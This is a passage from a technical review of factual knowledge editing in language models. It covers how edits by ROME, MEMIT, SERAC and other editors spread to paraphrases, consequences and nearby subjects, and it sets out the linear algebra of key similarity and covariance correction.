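Yao and colleagues' portability score tests similar things with three kinds of question. One replaces the subject with an alias, another reverses the relation, and the third, called "one-hop", resembles the consequence query. High scores on paraphrases did not lead to high scores on one-hop questions. On GPT-J, SERAC answered 99.41 percent of CounterFact paraphrases correctly but only 5.53 percent of one-hop questions, while ROME answered 50.91 percent of one-hop questions. The best one-hop result for any editor was 58.97 percent, from IKE on the larger GPT-NeoX-20B. IKE puts the new fact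 and some worked examples in the prompt.

The two studies differ on how accurately edited models handle aliases. In RippleEdits, accuracy was at least 86.8 percent in every setting, but Yao and colleagues report 37.42 percent for ROME on GPT-J and 27.73 percent for MEMIT. One likely reason is that Cohen and colleagues dropped queries that the model had answered wrongly before the edit, which would remove many aliases that the model did not recognize.

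These results all come from models released by early 2023. To cover newer models and a wider range of facts, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test set in *UniEdit* of 311,000 Wikidata entries across 25 subject areas. They replaced the handwritten lists with a single rule. Each query corresponds to a chain of triples and is in scope if that chain contains the whole edited triple. Otherwise it is out of scope, even if the chain contains part of the triple.

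An algorithm builds an in-scope query by starting from the edited triple, adding neighbouring triples to form a chain and choosing one item in the chain as the answer. For an out-of-scope query, it starts from a triple that shares the edit's subject, relation or object, or from a random item. A language model then turns the chain into a sentence. For example, one edit places the discovery of the Alkali meteorite in Nevada, and its in-scope query is for the lowest temperature ever recorded in the place where Alkali was discovered.

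Under this rule, the consequence query in the running example is in scope because its chain, which goes from Darrieux to English and from English to England, contains the edited triple. The query about her birthplace is out of scope because its chain shares only the subject with the edit.

But UniEdit's rule misses some consequences. If an edit gives someone a new mother, that person's siblings change too. A question about the siblings needs only a sibling triple, not the edited triple, so the rule puts the question out of scope, while the RippleEdits lists put it in scope. A researcher who measured generalization with one and locality with the other would make the same mistake as in the example of models A and B.

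These are Chen and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.68% | 51.81% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 69.00% | 93.54% |
| ROME | 75.81% | 51.38% | 95.12% |
| AlphaEdit | 84.09% | 55.10% | 98.72% |
| GRACE | 99.92% | 51.89% | 99.97% |
| T-Patcher | 73.03% | 49.83% | 83.27% |
| SERAC | 98.96% | 83.66% | 84.25% |
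| IKE | 93.54% | 89.52% | 80.79% |

The first row gives the unedited model's score, which is the baseline for the generalization scores. UniEdit's edits are true facts, and the unedited model already answered about half of the in-scope queries correctly. ROME and GRACE made essentially no improvement on that. SERAC and IKE generalized best but reduced locality. T-Patcher, which adds a new neuron for each edit, did badly on both.

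SERAC succeeds here, although it scored 5.53 percent on one-hop questions in 2023. Chen and colleagues attribute this success to training on example edits, which in this case include consequences. They also found that more complex queries usually made generalization harder but had little effect on locality, and sometimes improved it. They reason that a long, complicated question has less in common with the edit, so the edit is less likely to interfere with it.

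### What predicts where an edit spreads

Logic determines which answers should change after an edit, but the change itself depends on how the model stores its facts. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a measurable property of the model that predicts which consequences come through. They used gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability shows how to adjust each weight to make that answer more likely. For an edited fact $x$ and a related fact $y$, with questions $q$ and original answers $a$, they define

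$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

This is close to 1 if the two facts depend on the weights in the same way, and close to 0 if they depend on them in unrelated ways.

We might expect this to work because a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights changes the probability of any answer by about $\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y) \cdot \Delta\theta$. If the change follows the gradient for fact $x$, its effect on fact $y$ is proportional to the cosine between the two gradients. Real edits are not small steps along the gradient of the old answer, so the relationship has to be tested.

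Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on RippleEdits, using ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. GradSim's correlation with the edited model's performance was as high as 0.85 on queries whose answers should change.

Gradient similarity also helps explain some strange errors. One edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. The edited model should then give "Arabic" as the language DiCaprio speaks, but it tended to give "Syria". Qin and colleagues call this over-rippling, and found that "Syria" as an answer to the language question had a gradient much more similar to the edit's than "Arabic" did. The negated prompt, about the country of which DiCaprio is *not* a citizen, had a gradient very similar to the original prompt's, and the edit made "Syria" more likely for both. By contrast, gradients for the same fact in English and Chinese had almost no similarity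 in the bilingual model Baichuan, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

GradSim gives some idea of which consequences an edit will reach, but not of which other facts it will damage. On the preservation and relation specificity queries, which test locality because their answers should stay the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the right answer's probability. Where they did find a correlation, they caution that they did not show causation. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly traces unwanted changes to correlations between the model's internal representations. In both accounts, edits spread between facts that are close together inside the model, whether or not the facts are logically connected.

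In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared editing with unlearning, which tries to remove information from a trained model. They arranged facts from biology, economics, history and physics in hierarchies from broad concepts to specific details, and applied an editor (AlphaEdit) and an unlearning method (ReLearn) to 13 models. They conclude that editing over-spreads, changing related facts by accident, while unlearning under-spreads, leaving in place related facts that should have been removed. In one example of over-spreading, editing the year DNA's double helix was discovered also changes the year for RNA.

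The main evidence for this asymmetry is weak, because the measurements mix up the narrow and wide views. Luo and colleagues formally define over-spreading as the average change in the model's predictions on related questions, so a consequence that updates correctly counts as over-spreading. In practice, they estimate it as one minus the accuracy on multi-hop questions, so an edit that never reaches those questions counts too. They are also inconsistent about where in the hierarchy the problem is worst, naming the higher levels in their introduction but the lower ones in their results section.

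A separate test, in which GPT-4o judged open-ended answers, provides better support. Luo and colleagues report over-spreading rates of 35 percent for editing and 15 percent for unlearning. Incomplete forgetting was more common with unlearning, at 35 percent compared with 20 percent for editing.

### Why the edit data cannot settle the answer

Ye and colleagues argue that a more basic cause of the poor results on consequences is that an edit request contains no information about them. Their argument is about what it means for a model to fit the edit.

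1. Let $x^*$ be the edit sentence, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", with tokens $x^*_1, \dots, x^*_n$. The target distribution $p$ gives this sentence all the probability. The KL divergence from the target to the edited model is then

$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, P_{\theta'}] = -\log P_{\theta'}(x^*) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{\theta'}(x^*_i \mid x^*_1, \dots, x^*_{i-1})$$

2. Each term in the sum is about how the model continues some beginning of the edit sentence. (Most editors count only the terms for the answer, here "English", which makes no difference to the argument.)

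3. Let $z$ be the consequence query, "The country where Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue originated is". The edit sentence does not begin this way, so $p(z) = 0$, and the model's continuation of $z$ appears nowhere in the sum.

4. Now take two models that fit the edit sentence equally well, one of which continues $z$ with "England" and the other with "France". Their KL divergence is the same, so fitting the edit cannot favour one over the other. Ye and colleagues call this non-identifiability.

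5. Something other than the edit data must therefore determine which model the editor produces. Ye and colleagues call these influences inductive biases. They include the original weights, the layers that the editor is allowed to change and settings such as the learning rate.

The reasoning is sound, but it applies to far more than consequences. The prompt about Montesquieu also has zero probability in the edit data, so fitting the edit does not require the model to keep "French" as its answer there. Most paraphrases of the edit prompt have zero probability too, so fitting the edit does not require the new answer to them either. The argument therefore shows that the edit data lack information needed for both generalization and locality, but not that the two conflict. An edit can also succeed without a guarantee, because the original weights still strongly influence the model's answers. The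 locality scores on UniEdit show that a modest change to those weights leaves most answers unchanged.

An editor can have biases its designers did not intend. MEMIT and many of its successors use a learning rate of 0.5 to compute the subject's new internal vector. A later variant, MEMIT-LTI, adds three constraints to stop the model from giving the new object where it does not belong. Ye and colleagues found that plain MEMIT with a learning rate of 0.01 and more optimization steps beat MEMIT-LTI on every measure they compared. The model learns the edit at either learning rate, but it behaves differently on other inputs.

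Ye and colleagues describe three ways to deal with the missing information. The most direct is to add consequences to the edit data. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) searches Wikidata for facts whose object is the edited subject, then joins them to the edit to make two-hop prompts. For Darrieux, such a prompt might be about the mother tongue of the star of a particular film. This method takes extra data and computation, and still leaves out any consequence that nobody thought to add.

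Another option is to build better biases by hand, as locate-then-edit methods do when they use research on where models store facts. The third is to learn the biases from example edits with a hypernetwork. Ye and colleagues doubt that there are enough good examples to learn from, but *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* reports strong results for an editor of this type, IBKE. After training on UniEdit, IBKE scored 95.88 percent on generalization and 96.34 percent on locality with GPT-J on UniEdit's test queries. On MQuAKE, a different set of multi-hop questions, its generalization was only 56.32 percent. A small amount of extra training data, including some from MQuAKE, raised this to 95.11 percent. These results fit the non-identifiability argument, since the editor does well on the kinds of consequence that its training data cover.

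### Working out consequences in chat

Tests of a fact's consequences usually require the model to answer immediately. In a typical portability test, the model receives an unfinished sentence about the job of Thomas Davis Lamb's father, and the score depends on whether the next tokens match the right answer. The model has no chance to work out who the father is first. Ye and colleagues call this direct generalization, because the weight change has to link the new question directly to its answer.

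A model that can reason has another way to reach the consequences of an edit. Ye and colleagues treat each relation as a function from subjects to objects. The Darrieux edit changes one value, so that $\varphi_{\text{mother tongue}}(\text{Darrieux}) = \text{English}$. The model already has $\varphi_{\text{country of origin}}(\text{English}) = \text{England}$. If it also has a general procedure for combining facts, it can apply the two functions in turn and reach "England", even though England was not part of the edit. Ye and colleagues call this compositional generalization. They argue that recent training methods have strengthened it, but mostly in the chat format, which editing tests rarely use.

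To test this, they edited four chat models with four editors, making one counterfactual edit at a time. They then put multi-hop questions to the edited models as ordinary user messages, with no instruction to reason step by step. The questions came from EVOKE, a test set that draws on CounterFact and RippleEdits. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded each reply from 0 to 5 on whether it reasoned from the new fact. These are the average grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

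| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

The unedited models score close to zero, so the improvement comes from the edits. ROME's scores are surprisingly good, since it was not designed for multi-hop questions.

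Most grades for ROME on Qwen3.5-9B were at the extremes, with 56.7 percent of replies getting the top grade and 24.2 percent getting zero. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that the model usually either uses the new fact throughout or does not use it at all. Among the correct replies, 81.3 percent worked through the first fact and then the second, compared with 75 percent for the unedited model on the original facts. On a sample of 100 replies, human graders gave nearly the same average grade as the language model grader (3.17 against 3.21).

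In one sample, an edit moved Wanne-Eickel Central, a German railway station, to Switzerland. When asked about the languages of the station's country, Qwen3.5-9B correctly listed Switzerland's four official languages, but it also placed the station in the canton of Aargau, which was not part of the edit. Another edit made Tamil the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a play by Federico García Lorca. The model then called the play a Tamil epic poem and named places where Tamil is an official language. The grading rewards using the new fact, and a reply can get a high grade despite minor errors elsewhere. Reasoning can also undo an edit. In one reply that got zero, the model began with the new fact, then retracted it and answered from the old one.

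Two of Ye and colleagues' broader claims are less well supported. They report a strong correlation between a model's general ability and its score, which holds for ROME and MEMIT across these four models. With fine-tuning, however, the smallest model beat both Llama and Mistral. They also contrast the chat results with poor results on the same questions in the older format, but the older test used a different measure. It counted how often the edit's new object was more probable than the right answer, which happened on 30.17 percent of questions for ROME on Qwen3.5-9B. Without a score on the same scale for both formats, it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from chat.

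Even so, the results weaken the case for requiring the weight change alone to produce every consequence. The unedited Qwen3.5-9B usually worked out its own answers to these questions step by step, so a test that forbids intermediate steps holds edited facts to a higher standard than the model meets for facts it learned in training. Cohen and colleagues also reported good results in 2023 from putting the new fact in the prompt, which suggests that models could already draw many of the right conclusions from a fact given to them there.

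This separates two questions that the wide view tends to conflate: which answers should change after an edit, and which of them the weight change must produce directly. "England" can be the right answer to the consequence query even if the editor changes only Darrieux's mother tongue. A narrow change to the weights could then satisfy the wide definition of scope, and the editor would have less reason to make a broader change that reduces locality. The edits in Ye and colleagues' experiments were not that narrow, since the edited models often gave the new object as the answer to other questions about the same subject.

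Reasoning is also unlikely to reach every consequence. It helps most when the question leads the model through the edited fact, as multi-hop questions do. If an edit changes someone's mother, a question about that person's siblings doesn't necessarily lead the model to the mother, and it may recall the siblings it learned in training. Ye and colleagues' chat experiments did not test this kind of consequence separately. Where the model stores the old consequence as a separate fact, an editor may still have to change that fact.

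## How a change to the weights spreads to similar inputs

The editor's design determines how the edited model answers other prompts, because the edit sentence does not. ROME changes one matrix, and every input that passes through it receives some share of the change. A short formula gives the effect on any other input, which depends on how closely that input resembles the edited subject at that point in the model. ROME has no step that sorts inputs into those inside the scope and those outside it.

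### How ROME writes a fact

Each layer of the model contains a small network that processes every token separately. Its first half turns the token's internal vector into a longer vector $k$, and its second half multiplies $k$ by a matrix $W$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that maps a key, $k$, to a value, $v = Wk$. At the last token of a person's name, the key identifies the person and the value carries facts about them.

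To make the Darrieux edit, ROME first needs a key for Danielle Darrieux. The vector at "Darrieux" varies with the words before it, so ROME runs the model on 20 short random texts $x_j$, each followed by her name $s$, and takes the average:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The averaging helps a little. Without the random texts, ROME's overall score on CounterFact, which combines reliability, generalization and locality, fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Longer texts made almost no difference.

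This key represents the subject but not the relation, so prompts about Darrieux's birthplace produce nearly the same key as prompts about her mother tongue. This is one reason editing one fact about a subject can affect others. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports cosine similarities close to 1 for such keys.

In the second step, ROME finds the new value, a vector $v_*$. When $v_*$ replaces the layer's output at "Darrieux", the model should complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". ROME searches for $v_*$ in at most 20 gradient steps, keeping the weights fixed. It penalizes changes in how the model continues "Danielle Darrieux is a", so that the model still describes her as an actress.

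Finally, ROME changes $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the existing keys and values, the task is to minimize $\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2$ subject to $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The solution takes four steps:

1. Assume that the original $W$ is the best fit to the stored pairs. It then satisfies $WKK^\top = VK^\top$.
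2. The constraint adds one term, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$, so that $\hat{W}KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$.
3. Subtract the first equation from the second and write $C = KK^\top$. This gives $\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$.
4. Substitute this into $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ to find $\Lambda = (v_* - Wk_*)/(k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*)$.

Nobody has a list of the keys that a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys that the model produces while processing Wikipedia text. They sample every kind of token, not just names. $C$ describes how keys are usually distributed, including which directions are common and which are rare.

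### The share that another input receives

Now let $x$ be the key of some other input. Multiplying it by the new matrix gives

$$\hat{W}x = Wx + \beta(x)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \beta(x) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} x}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

For an input $x$, the edited layer produces its old output $Wx$ plus $\beta(x)$ times a fixed vector, the change the edit made for Darrieux. The numerator of $\beta(x)$ is the whitened similarity between $x$ and the edited key, which is their similarity after correcting for how keys are usually distributed. $\beta(x)$ is 1 for the edited key itself and 0 for a key with no whitened similarity to it. It can also be negative, or greater than 1 if $x$ is a long vector.

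This is the scope that ROME actually gives an edit. It has no sharp boundary, and whether an answer changes depends on how much of the edit is needed to override the old answer.

The minimization in the last step only limits the disturbance to stored keys, and has no term for extending the edit to paraphrases. A paraphrase receives the edit to the extent that its key resembles $k_*$. The random texts are the only part of ROME that accounts for other contexts.

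Other locate-then-edit methods work in much the same way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, write the updates of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit in a common form. For a single edit in a single layer, their formulas imply that each input's share, relative to the edited key's, is

$$\beta_M(x) = \frac{k_*^\top M x}{k_*^\top M k_*}$$

For ROME and MEMIT, $M$ is $C^{-1}$. For AlphaEdit, it is a projection that removes the directions stored keys use most. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also make slightly less than the full change at the edited key, which scales the change at every other input by the same factor. When an editor stores many facts in one matrix, their effects add up, and some of the mathematical arguments about limits start from this fact.

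The formula also shows which subjects can be edited with the least effect on other inputs. If $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, the average of $\beta(x)^2$ over that text is $1/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$. An edit therefore spreads least, on average, when the subject's key points in a direction that few other keys share. Liu and colleagues call $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$, up to a constant, the editability of an edit. Their editor, GEDIT, uses it to restrict easy edits more tightly than hard ones.

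However, a low average does not guarantee that an edit leaves nearby subjects unchanged. Text about Montesquieu makes up a tiny fraction of the tokens in Wikipedia, so an edit could break the model's answer about his native language while barely changing the average.

### A conflict between two keys

Suppose that keys have two dimensions, that $C$ is the identity matrix and that the edited key is $k_* = (1, 0)$. The share $\beta(x)$ is then the first coordinate of $x$. Suppose also that an answer flips when it receives at least 45 percent of the change.

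| Input | Key | Share of the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | (1, 0) | 100% | New answer, correct |
| Paraphrase | (0.4, 0.92) | 40% | Old answer, wrong |
| Nearby subject | (0.5, 0.87) | 50% | New answer, wrong |

This edit fails on both generalization and locality, and multiplying the change $v_* - Wk_*$ by a factor $c$ cannot fix both. Correcting the paraphrase requires $0.4c \geq 0.45$, so $c$ must be at least 1.125. But leaving the nearby subject intact requires $0.5c < 0.45$, so $c$ must be below 0.9. A stronger edit fixes the paraphrase but does more damage to the nearby subject, so a researcher who plotted the results for several strengths would see a tradeoff.

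With different keys, the tradeoff disappears. If the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.8 and the nearby subject 0.1, any $c$ from about 0.56 up to 4.5 works, including the original strength of 1. When all inputs flip at the same threshold, a suitable strength exists only if every in-scope input has a larger share than every out-of-scope input. (If the thresholds differ, divide each share by its threshold before comparing.)

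A better-designed change to the same matrix would not help in the first example. The neighbour's key is about 0.12 times the edited key plus 0.95 times the paraphrase's key. The change is linear, so if the edit prompt and the paraphrase each receive at least 45 percent, the neighbour must receive at least 48 percent.

But this depends on there being only two dimensions. Real keys have thousands, and a neighbour's key will rarely be an exact combination of two others. Suppose the keys are $(1, 0, 0)$ for the edit, $(0.4, 0.92, 0)$ for the paraphrase and $(0.5, 0, 0.87)$ for the neighbour. ROME still gives the paraphrase a 40 percent share and the neighbour 50 percent. An editor that used the direction $(1, 0.6, -0.5)$ instead of $k_*$ would give the paraphrase 95 percent and the neighbour under 7 percent. But choosing that direction requires the paraphrase's and neighbour's keys, and the edit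 request supplies neither.

Separating similar keys also takes a larger change to the weights. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* gives a bound for an edit that must keep one other key's output exactly the same. If the two keys have cosine similarity $d$, the bound implies that the smallest possible weight change is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1-d^2}$. Compared with an edit without this constraint, the minimum is 1.15 times as large at a similarity of 0.5 and 7.1 times as large at 0.99. A larger change can disturb other inputs left out of the calculation.

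*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) measures how often an edit is closer to a neighbour, here an unrelated prompt that uses similar words, than to a paraphrase. This happened in 46 percent of cases for T5-small, 10 percent for GPT-2 XL and 11 percent for Llama-2-7B. These figures are based on distances between the models' internal vectors for prompts, not whitened similarities at ROME's layer, so they show only roughly how common the conflict is. When a small trained network rearranged the vectors, the shares fell to 6.4, 2.8 and 0 percent.

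The RippleEdits results in the pressure-aware optimization paper fit the same account. Across five editors on GPT-J, the edited models gave the right new answer for 62.5 percent of the related facts that should have changed, but lost the right answer for 64.7 percent of those that should have stayed the same. Damage was more common when a fact's key was closer to the edited key. Correct updates were most common at moderate similarity and could become rarer at high similarity. The data are correlational, but $\beta$ may explain the decline at high similarity. A consequence of the Darrieux edit needs the answer "England", but a key very close to $k_*$ receives the change that produces "English".

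### Measured similarities between keys

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, turn the conflict into two bounds on whitened similarity. To simplify the problem, they assume that the edited layer affects the final answer through a single attention layer, which carries information from the subject to the end of the prompt. Any key $k_s$ that refers to the edited subject must satisfy

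$$k_s^\top C^{-1}k_* \;\geq\; \frac{\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2}{\|(w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})^\top W_V\|\,\|v_*\|}$$

and any unrelated key $k_o$ must satisfy

$$|k_o^\top C^{-1}k_*| \;\leq\; \frac{\epsilon_3}{\max_w \|w - w_{\text{new}}\|\,\|W_V\|\,\|v_*\|}$$

Here $\epsilon_1$ is the old answer's lead in score before the edit, $\epsilon_2$ is the lead that the new answer should have afterwards, and $\epsilon_3$ is the margin that protects the unrelated answer. The model uses the vectors $w$ to score each token, and $W_V$ is a matrix in the attention layer.

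The length of the new value, $\|v_*\|$, is in the denominator of both bounds. A longer value lets the edit reach less similar keys, but it lowers the similarity limit for unrelated keys by the same proportion, just as changing $c$ did in the example.

Under the paper's assumptions, an edit that violates the first bound cannot succeed. The second bound is a worst-case guarantee. It assumes that the change points in the most harmful direction possible, so an unrelated key can exceed the limit and still keep its answer.

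To see whether real keys meet these requirements, Yan and colleagues measured whitened similarity in Llama-2-7B on 100 CounterFact samples, scaled so that a subject's similarity to itself is 1.0. When they replaced the subject's name with another name for the same thing, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", the similarity generally fell below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of random keys. Shuffling the tokens in the name had a similar effect. When they kept the name but put 512 tokens of unrelated text in front of the prompt, the similarity ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

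Edits often worked despite these low similarities. After single edits with ROME, the model gave the new answer for about 61 percent of rephrased subjects and about 90 percent of prompts with long unrelated text, but only 13 percent of shuffled names. The last failure matters less because a shuffled name like "ia Sloven" doesn't refer to anything. Many inputs that receive less than 40 percent of the edit must therefore still switch to the new answer. One likely reason is that the edits are large. Yan and colleagues found that ROME's new values were much longer than the values they replaced, and a small share of a large change can be enough to change the answer, including for neighbours.

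They also looked for collisions, in which unrelated text has a key close to the edited subject's. They searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the keys most similar to those of CounterFact subjects:

| Subject | End of the most similar unrelated text | Whitened similarity (unscaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | "assists. Kobe" | 3,898.8 |
| Emmitt Smith | "Kevin Millwood, Tom Glavine" | 8,469.9 |
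| BMW Z3 | "The Toyota Celica" | 3,570.2 |

The matches make some sense, since Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant were both basketball stars and the Z3 and the Celica are both sports cars. An editor that relies on these keys could change a fact about Bryant while editing one about Jordan. But the scores don't show what share of a Jordan edit would reach Bryant, because they are not scaled by the subject's similarity to itself. They are also the most extreme cases from a very large search, so they don't show how often close matches cause errors.

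### Learned keys

If the model's own keys are in the wrong places, one option is to move them. Yan and colleagues' Robust Edit Pathway (REP) adds a small trained module in front of the edited matrix:

$$\hat{k} = k + g(k)\,p(k)$$

The function $p$ computes a correction to the key, and the gate $g$ determines for each token whether to apply it. Training pulls the keys of rephrased, shuffled and long-context versions of the subject towards $k_*$ while holding $k_*$ in place. The training objective scales every key to the same length before measuring similarity, because the module could otherwise raise the score by making the keys longer.

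Yan and colleagues tested REP on 400 facts, one edit at a time. The table gives percentages without and with REP for ROME, MEMIT and EMMET, a relative of ROME that can edit in batches. "New names" are rephrased subjects that were not in the module's training data.

| Model | Editor | Paraphrases | Names seen in training | New names | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 63.8 → 66.9 | 61.0 → 88.0 | 62.6 → 75.5 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
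| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 71.9 → 74.2 | 73.3 → 89.9 | 73.4 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | EMMET | 63.0 → 68.4 | 59.7 → 94.4 | 60.9 → 82.9 | 93.8 → 92.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | ROME | 69.4 → 73.1 | 63.2 → 81.0 | 62.7 → 75.6 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | MEMIT | 75.6 → 79.7 | 75.9 → 95.7 | 74.8 → 89.7 | 90.3 → 81.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | EMMET | 72.2 → 78.5 | 71.5 → 92.9 | 70.5 → 89.2 | 92.5 → 76.4 |

REP clearly helps with new names for a subject, although the improvement is larger for names it was trained on. It helps much less with ordinary paraphrases, where the gain is 2 to 6 points. The paper's headline gain of 66.4 points comes from the least realistic test, which used EMMET on shuffled names that were in the module's training data.

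The loss of locality depends heavily on the model. The paper's main text reports a loss of at most 1.6 points, which is right for Llama-2. On Qwen2, the full results in the appendix show losses of 4.6 points for ROME, 8.5 for MEMIT and 16.1 for EMMET. Moving the keys can therefore greatly reduce the conflict in one model, but in another the module also seems to move other subjects' keys. A higher gate threshold improved locality in Yan and colleagues' tests, but past a certain point it reduced the gains on rephrased subjects.

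### The covariance trap

REP changes the keys and keeps the correction $C^{-1}$. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* argues that the correction itself is a problem, because it can turn a small difference between a statement and a question into a large one.

Another two-dimensional example shows how. Suppose that keys vary a lot in the first direction and very little in the second, so that

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

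Let the edited key, from a statement, be $(1, 0.2)$. A question about the same fact has the key $(1, 0.05)$, and a different subject has the key $(1, -0.05)$. The cosine similarity between the statement and the question is 0.99. These are the shares of the edit that the other two inputs receive:

| Correction | Question about the edited fact | Different subject |
|---|---|---|
| $C^{-1}$ | 40% | 0% |
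| None (identity matrix) | 97% | 95% |

With $C^{-1}$, the edit depends mainly on the direction in which the keys rarely vary and little on what they have in common. This leaves the other subject completely unaffected, but the question receives less than half of the edit. Without $C^{-1}$, the edit affects the question and the other subject almost equally.

Real keys also use some directions much more than others. In layer 8 of Llama3-8B and GPT-J, Liu and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of singular values, which measure how strongly keys use each direction, made up over 23 percent of the total. The average singular value was close to zero. Inverting $C$ gives the least-used directions very large weight.

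The covariance trap paper studies this when an editor changes several facts about one subject at once, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters, which is a harder setting than ROME's. The strongest existing method for this, MEMIT-Merge, finds a single value that has to produce all the new answers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the keys for a statement, a question and an instruction about the same fact had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92. Yan and colleagues found much lower similarities, but they changed the subject's name and measured similarity after whitening, so the two results don't contradict each other.

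The paper compares two lengths, the deviation $D$ and the tolerance $R$. $D$ is the distance between the changes that the statement's key and the question's key receive. For an update at a single key, $D$ is $|1 - \beta|$ times the size of the edit. $R$ is the amount of random noise that the new value can absorb while still producing the right answer at least 90 percent of the time. The paper hypothesizes that an edit generalizes if $D$ is no larger than $R$.

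| Model | $D$ with $C$ | $D$ with the identity matrix | $R$, several facts per subject | $R$, one fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.1 | 17.4 | 23.3 | 92.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 10.2 |

Removing the correction brings the deviation below the tolerance on Qwen but not on Llama. The last column shows why the problem attracted little attention in tests of single edits. A value that has to produce only one new answer tolerates far more noise, so the model can still answer correctly when the question misses part of the edit. The paper attributes this tolerance to overfitting, since the model tends to produce the new object whenever the subject comes up.

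These measurements are better evidence than the paper's derivation, which assumes that $k_*^\top C^{-1}\delta$ is approximately zero, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two keys. The edit acts on $\delta$ only through that product, so if the product were exactly zero, the deviation would be zero and there would be no trap.

The proposed remedy, RoSE, has two parts. It replaces $C$ with the identity matrix to reduce the deviation, and it optimizes the new value on eight differently worded templates for each relation to increase the tolerance. These are the results for questions in instruction form, in percent:

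| Model | Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MEMIT-Merge | 75.1 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RoSE | 87.3 | 66.9 | 64.8 |

RoSE gains 8 to 12 points on reliability and generalization and loses at most half a point on locality. Removing either of its parts lowered both reliability and generalization, so the correction accounts for only some of the improvement.

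The small loss of locality is surprising, given how badly the edit without $C^{-1}$ affected the other subject in the example. The paper argues that different subjects need no further separation because their keys are already nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 in Qwen and 0.11 in Llama. That may be true of most pairs of subjects, but the locality test uses unrelated facts, which are the easiest to protect. The similarity between the iPhone 11 and iPhone 16 was around 0.5. After an edit saying that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, the RoSE model also attributed the iPhone 11 to Musk. MEMIT-Merge, which keeps $C$, made the same mistake. The evidence supports dropping the correction when subjects are clearly different, but it doesn't show what happens with the nearby subjects that CounterFact tests.

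An editor can also keep $C$ but estimate it from more suitable text. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. These models normally process partly masked text, and estimating $C$ from such text instead of ordinary text improved generalization to paraphrases by 2.6 percentage points.

The text used to compute $C$ also affects locality. *Moir* (2026) reports that when this text is a narrow sample, editing quickly erodes a model's specialized knowledge. Directions that matter for a specialized field look almost unused in such a sample, so the editor treats them as safe places for changes.

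## Why edits spill over to other statements about the same subject

Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME and MEMIT use a key that represents the subject but not the relation. One reason is that a left-to-right model processes each token using only the tokens before it. In "Danielle Darrieux was born in", the model processes "Darrieux" before "was born in", so the key at "Darrieux" is the same in every sentence that starts with her name, whichever fact the sentence is about.

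When the relation comes before the subject, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the vector at "Darrieux" can contain some information about the relation. But ROME averages the key over random texts, which leaves this information out. An edit to her mother tongue is therefore applied at almost full strength to a prompt about her birthplace.

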